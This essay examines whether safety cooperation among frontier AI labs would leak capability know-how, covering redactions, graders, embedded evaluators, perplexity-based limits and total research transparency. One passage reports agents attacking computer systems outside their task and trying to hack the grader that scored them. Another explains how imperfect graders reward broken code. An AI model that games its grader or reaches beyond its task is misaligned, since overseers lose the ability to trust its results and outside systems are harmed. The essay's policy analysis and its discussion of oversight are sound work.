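Joint safety work would probably leak little capability know-how (knowledge of how to make AI models more capable, rather than safer) if labs kept to exchanging test results and warnings, as they do now. It would probably leak more if they began examining how their rivals train models. Labs are not publicly known to have done that together, so the evidence comes from what they try to hide and from research on alliances in other industries.

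### Who has voiced this fear?

The clearest statement comes from Anthropic, which in 2026 let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, study how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also defended the redactions, saying the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

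Anthropic worries about its customers too. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that the company restricted its model Claude Fable 5 on tasks in frontier AI development because it feared helping developers without comparable safeguards. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing one of the company's internal measures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

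Cotra (2026) warns in *Total research transparency would be nice* that full openness would essentially eliminate AI companies' intellectual property and erase much of the US lead over China.

None of these people was discussing joint safety research between two labs, and none said which lab would learn more. Those parts of the worry are inferred from alliance theory. The labs' statements are also weak evidence of how much would leak, because companies have other reasons for secrecy, such as hiding a weakness from customers.

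Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, has nearly the opposite concern. According to EconoTimes, Zarkesh argued in a letter to former colleagues that labs need communication, trust and shared standards, and that Anthropic could hardly lead by example after alienating the companies it wanted to influence.

### Safety methods that also make models more useful

The best-known safety method with a commercial use is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method because they wanted models to do what people intend. It also made models much better products. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model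 trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Safety and capability are still hard to separate in training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text and then train it further by reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. If Anthropic showed Google how it teaches harmlessness, it might also reveal how it chooses training tasks, scores answers and decides when to stop.

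*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. A lab that wants to prevent such behaviour needs graders that a model cannot fool, and better graders also produce more capable models.

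Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 50 work. The grader passes all the working programs but also 10 of the broken ones, so 17 per cent of the rewards go to broken programs. If a better grader passes only one broken program, that share falls to 2 per cent. Training is then less likely to teach the model to cheat and more likely to teach it to program well. A lab that explained its improved grader for safety reasons would therefore also help a rival train a model that programs better.

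Much other safety work would do little to improve capabilities. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas does not make it better at writing code. Neither does a collection of jailbreaks, so labs can exchange both with less concern.

### Why a hint could be enough

Frontier labs build similar models, so a researcher at one would probably understand another's training notes quickly. Suppose only one of ten training methods works, and each trial costs $20 million. A lab that tries them in random order needs 5.5 trials on average, or $110 million. If a rival's engineer mentions in passing that five of the ten failed, the average falls to three trials and the lab saves $50 million. That is more than half of the $90 million it would save by knowing the right method from the start.

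Serious safety review must also cover the places where such remarks are most likely. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that a model may do harm inside a company long before its release. Reviewers therefore need to see how a lab trains its models and uses them internally.

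*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what Anthropic cannot publish because it is commercially sensitive. So reviewers most need to see some of the information that a lab most wants to keep from its rivals.

A training pipeline may also be easier to copy than Toyota's production system was. Much of it is code and settings, which a rival could read in days, whereas GM had to change how thousands of people worked together. Researchers' judgement about which experiment to try next is more tacit, and a rival would need to work beside them to learn it.

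### What labs learn from each other anyway

Rival labs would keep learning from each other even if they never cooperated on safety, for instance when researchers change employers. The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) records that Amodei worked at Google Brain, then was vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, before he co-founded Anthropic. A safety alliance would hardly have taught Anthropic as much about OpenAI's methods as Amodei's experience there did.

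One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's recent speedup, according to Brinsa. This may be weak evidence that the company gained know-how from rivals, since new employees also add labor. But METR thought AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026.

Labs also publish safety methods so that others will use them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt safety innovations and responsible practices. When a published method also improves capability, every lab has access to it, including those that would never join an alliance.

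Rivals can also use each other's products. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that people learn much more about a model by using it than from test results or general descriptions of its behaviour. If so, a lab that sells access to a model has already revealed more about it than most joint tests would. Test results for an unreleased model do reveal something new. Learning that a rival's next model can do a month of research on its own would not tell a lab how to build such a model, but it might persuade the lab's board to pay for an attempt.

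How much of its lead a lab loses through joint work depends on how much sooner a rival learns its methods. If the rival would have discovered a method on its own after 12 months and joint work shortens this to three, the lab loses nine months of its lead. If departing staff would have taken the method to the rival after four months, the lab loses only one. Each month matters more when research is faster, because at twice the old pace, nine months of research produces as much progress as 18 months did before.

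A lab can also benefit from what its rival learns. After a serious accident with one company's model, governments might restrict every company, so each lab gains when the others' models become safer. Suppose a lab gains 0.4 from each piece of safety knowledge that a rival learns from it and loses 0.8 from each piece of capability know-how. A lab that passes on two pieces of safety knowledge and one of capability know-how breaks even, before counting anything it receives in return. It gains if it can share the same safety knowledge while revealing less capability know-how.

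### Who would gain more?

Researchers have not measured how much AI labs learn from each other's safety work, so any answer is an inference from other industries. In the simple model of distance between partners, learning is novelty multiplied by understanding. Distance is the same for both labs, but a lab that is behind will usually find more that is new in the leader's work than the leader will find in the lagging lab's work.

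| Lab | Novelty of what its partner knows | Understanding | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Follower with strong researchers | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Follower with few experts | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The strong follower learns three times as much as the leader, while the weak follower learns slightly less. The strong follower also needs enough computing power to try out what it has learned, because a hint that saves two $20 million trials is useless to a lab that cannot afford even one. The most likely winner is therefore a large company with good researchers, its own data centres, and models somewhat behind the best.

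In the 2025 cross-lab tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were each better at some things, so each company could be the student in one area and the teacher in another.

Relative scope, the share of a firm's markets that an alliance covers, is harder to apply because a safety alliance covers no product market, which gives every lab a relative scope of zero. Anything a lab earns from leaked capability know-how is then a private benefit, but some labs can earn more than others. Google can put a better model into its search engine, office software and phones, whereas Anthropic mainly sells its models and tools built on them. By Khanna's reasoning, Google would have more reason to learn.

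Google's wider range of products may matter less than it seems to, because Anthropic can sell a better model to companies in hundreds of markets without entering any of them itself. Those customers will pay for at least part of what the model is worth to them. The wider range plausibly gives Google an advantage, but probably a less important one than researchers and computing power.

### Embedded evaluators

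In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training pipelines. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal, and in November Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

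The evaluators would act as go-betweens, so rivals' researchers would not need to see each other's pipelines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the first such team, which works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace suggests what a rival could learn from such a team's reports. Between August and October 2026, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed researchers. Most of its team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and guessed that by October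 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase.

Even with most of the best evidence redacted, the report gives a rival reason to think that using AI to speed up research brings large gains. The rival might then move money from bigger training runs to tools for its own researchers. But the report does not explain which tools Anthropic's researchers use or how they use them, and a rival would need to know that to copy the gains.

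Evaluators can also leak information, especially if they work for several rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company and let the companies decide which non-public evidence it could publish, but not what it concluded. A METR researcher who had worked on all four companies' models would know things that no employee of any one company knew.

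METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out how the organisation tries to prevent leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everybody in the conversation knows which company made it. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns its staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, because if they denied having tested three labs' models and then declined to comment on a fourth, a listener would know which one they had tested.

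When staff are separated in this way, the people best placed to notice that two labs share a dangerous practice may not be allowed to discuss what they have seen. Separation also can't stop every outside attack. In a security update, METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public models in March, then probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. Keeping evaluators on the lab's own equipment should reduce this risk, though it also gives the lab more control over them.

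Outsiders can check less when a go-between withholds more information. METR acknowledged, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It could still correct Anthropic on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report, but the public needed only METR's conclusion to know that the two disagreed.

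Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the whole process around conclusions of this kind, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. If a lab claimed to monitor all its internal AI agents, for example, the evaluators could report that it missed a tenth of them without describing the monitor. This should protect capability know-how well, but evaluators may check only the claims that somebody thought to make.

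Cotra, who worked on METR's report on the four companies, describes the same problem in that work. METR had to show that each question was obviously connected to the risk of misaligned AI, so it could not ask a company to "describe your training process in detail". It could ask about dangers it already suspected, but had little chance of discovering others. Evaluators inside a company may notice more, if their access really is like an employee's.

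### Capability limits and perplexity

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits on model capability. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in return.

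A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p(i) is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are N tokens, then:

loss = −[ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)] ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08, and its perplexity is 8. Its uncertainty is equivalent to a uniform choice among eight tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that labs agreed not to go below.

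Perplexity shows how well pretraining worked but not how the lab did it. Kaplan notes, however, that labs rarely share such data, and that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A rival that sees an unreleased model's perplexity therefore gets an early indication of how strong it will be.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that nearly all its progress in that period came from training after pretraining. The figures then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2, and the next internal model is better still. A lab that had concluded from its own disappointing results that pretraining was exhausted would now have good reason to look again, though it would still have to find the improvements itself. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the pattern is partly an artefact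 of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Labs' perplexity figures are hard to compare because labs split text into tokens differently and test on different data. A common limit on perplexity would need a common test, and the better that test made the limit work, the more precisely it would show rivals how far apart they were.

A go-between could reduce this problem by running the test and announcing only whether a lab had reached the limit. With a limit of 5, labs at 5.1 and 7 would look the same. Rivals would still learn when a lab reached the limit, but not how quickly it was approaching.

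OpenAI and Anthropic have shown each other similar kinds of figures, so the exchange seems fairly even. A lab that publishes nothing can still read both sets. Mowshowitz has called on Google and the other frontier labs to publish their own figures.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The computing figures could be the most useful of these to a rival if they showed how much a lab used for each stage of training. An intermediary could check such details privately and publish only broad shares.

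### Total research transparency

*AI 2040*, the "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, goes much further. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, delay superintelligence until 2040 and make AI research public. As Cotra describes it, anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments.

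This would give a rival access to almost all of a lab's written capability know-how. Dozens of companies would catch up with the frontier. Leakage to followers is one of the plan's purposes, because it would keep one project from gaining an overwhelming lead.

A go-between would have little left to withhold. The plan protects model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that serve customers would also stay private. Because the weights stay secret, a follower would have to train its own model rather than run the leader's, so companies with a lot of computing power would still gain more from the published research than those without it.

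Cotra thinks total transparency would make AI much easier to govern. Outside scientists would not have to know in advance which facts would matter, and could discuss what they found with anyone. Once people agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check who was using it. Cotra expects researchers at competing companies to be especially good at this scrutiny, since they have the most relevant expertise and a strong incentive to expose a rival. That expertise would also allow them to learn the most from whatever they inspected.

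One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, dangerously capable. This is a serious problem for the plan, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. The reader also thinks companies would still race to make discoveries, since the first to use one has an advantage even if everybody can read about it. That advantage would be smaller than it is now, but a lead of a few weeks could matter if research is moving quickly. In the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, another participant calls the compulsory sharing "forced IP diffusion" and disputes the claim that it would hardly affect the labs' profits.

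Cotra does not expect governments to impose total transparency on some of the world's most powerful companies. Cotra thinks a more limited system based on third-party auditing, which METR is trying to develop, is more likely. Such a system can achieve a great deal, in Cotra's view, but anything short of full transparency will make it harder to know whether to trust the most powerful AI systems.
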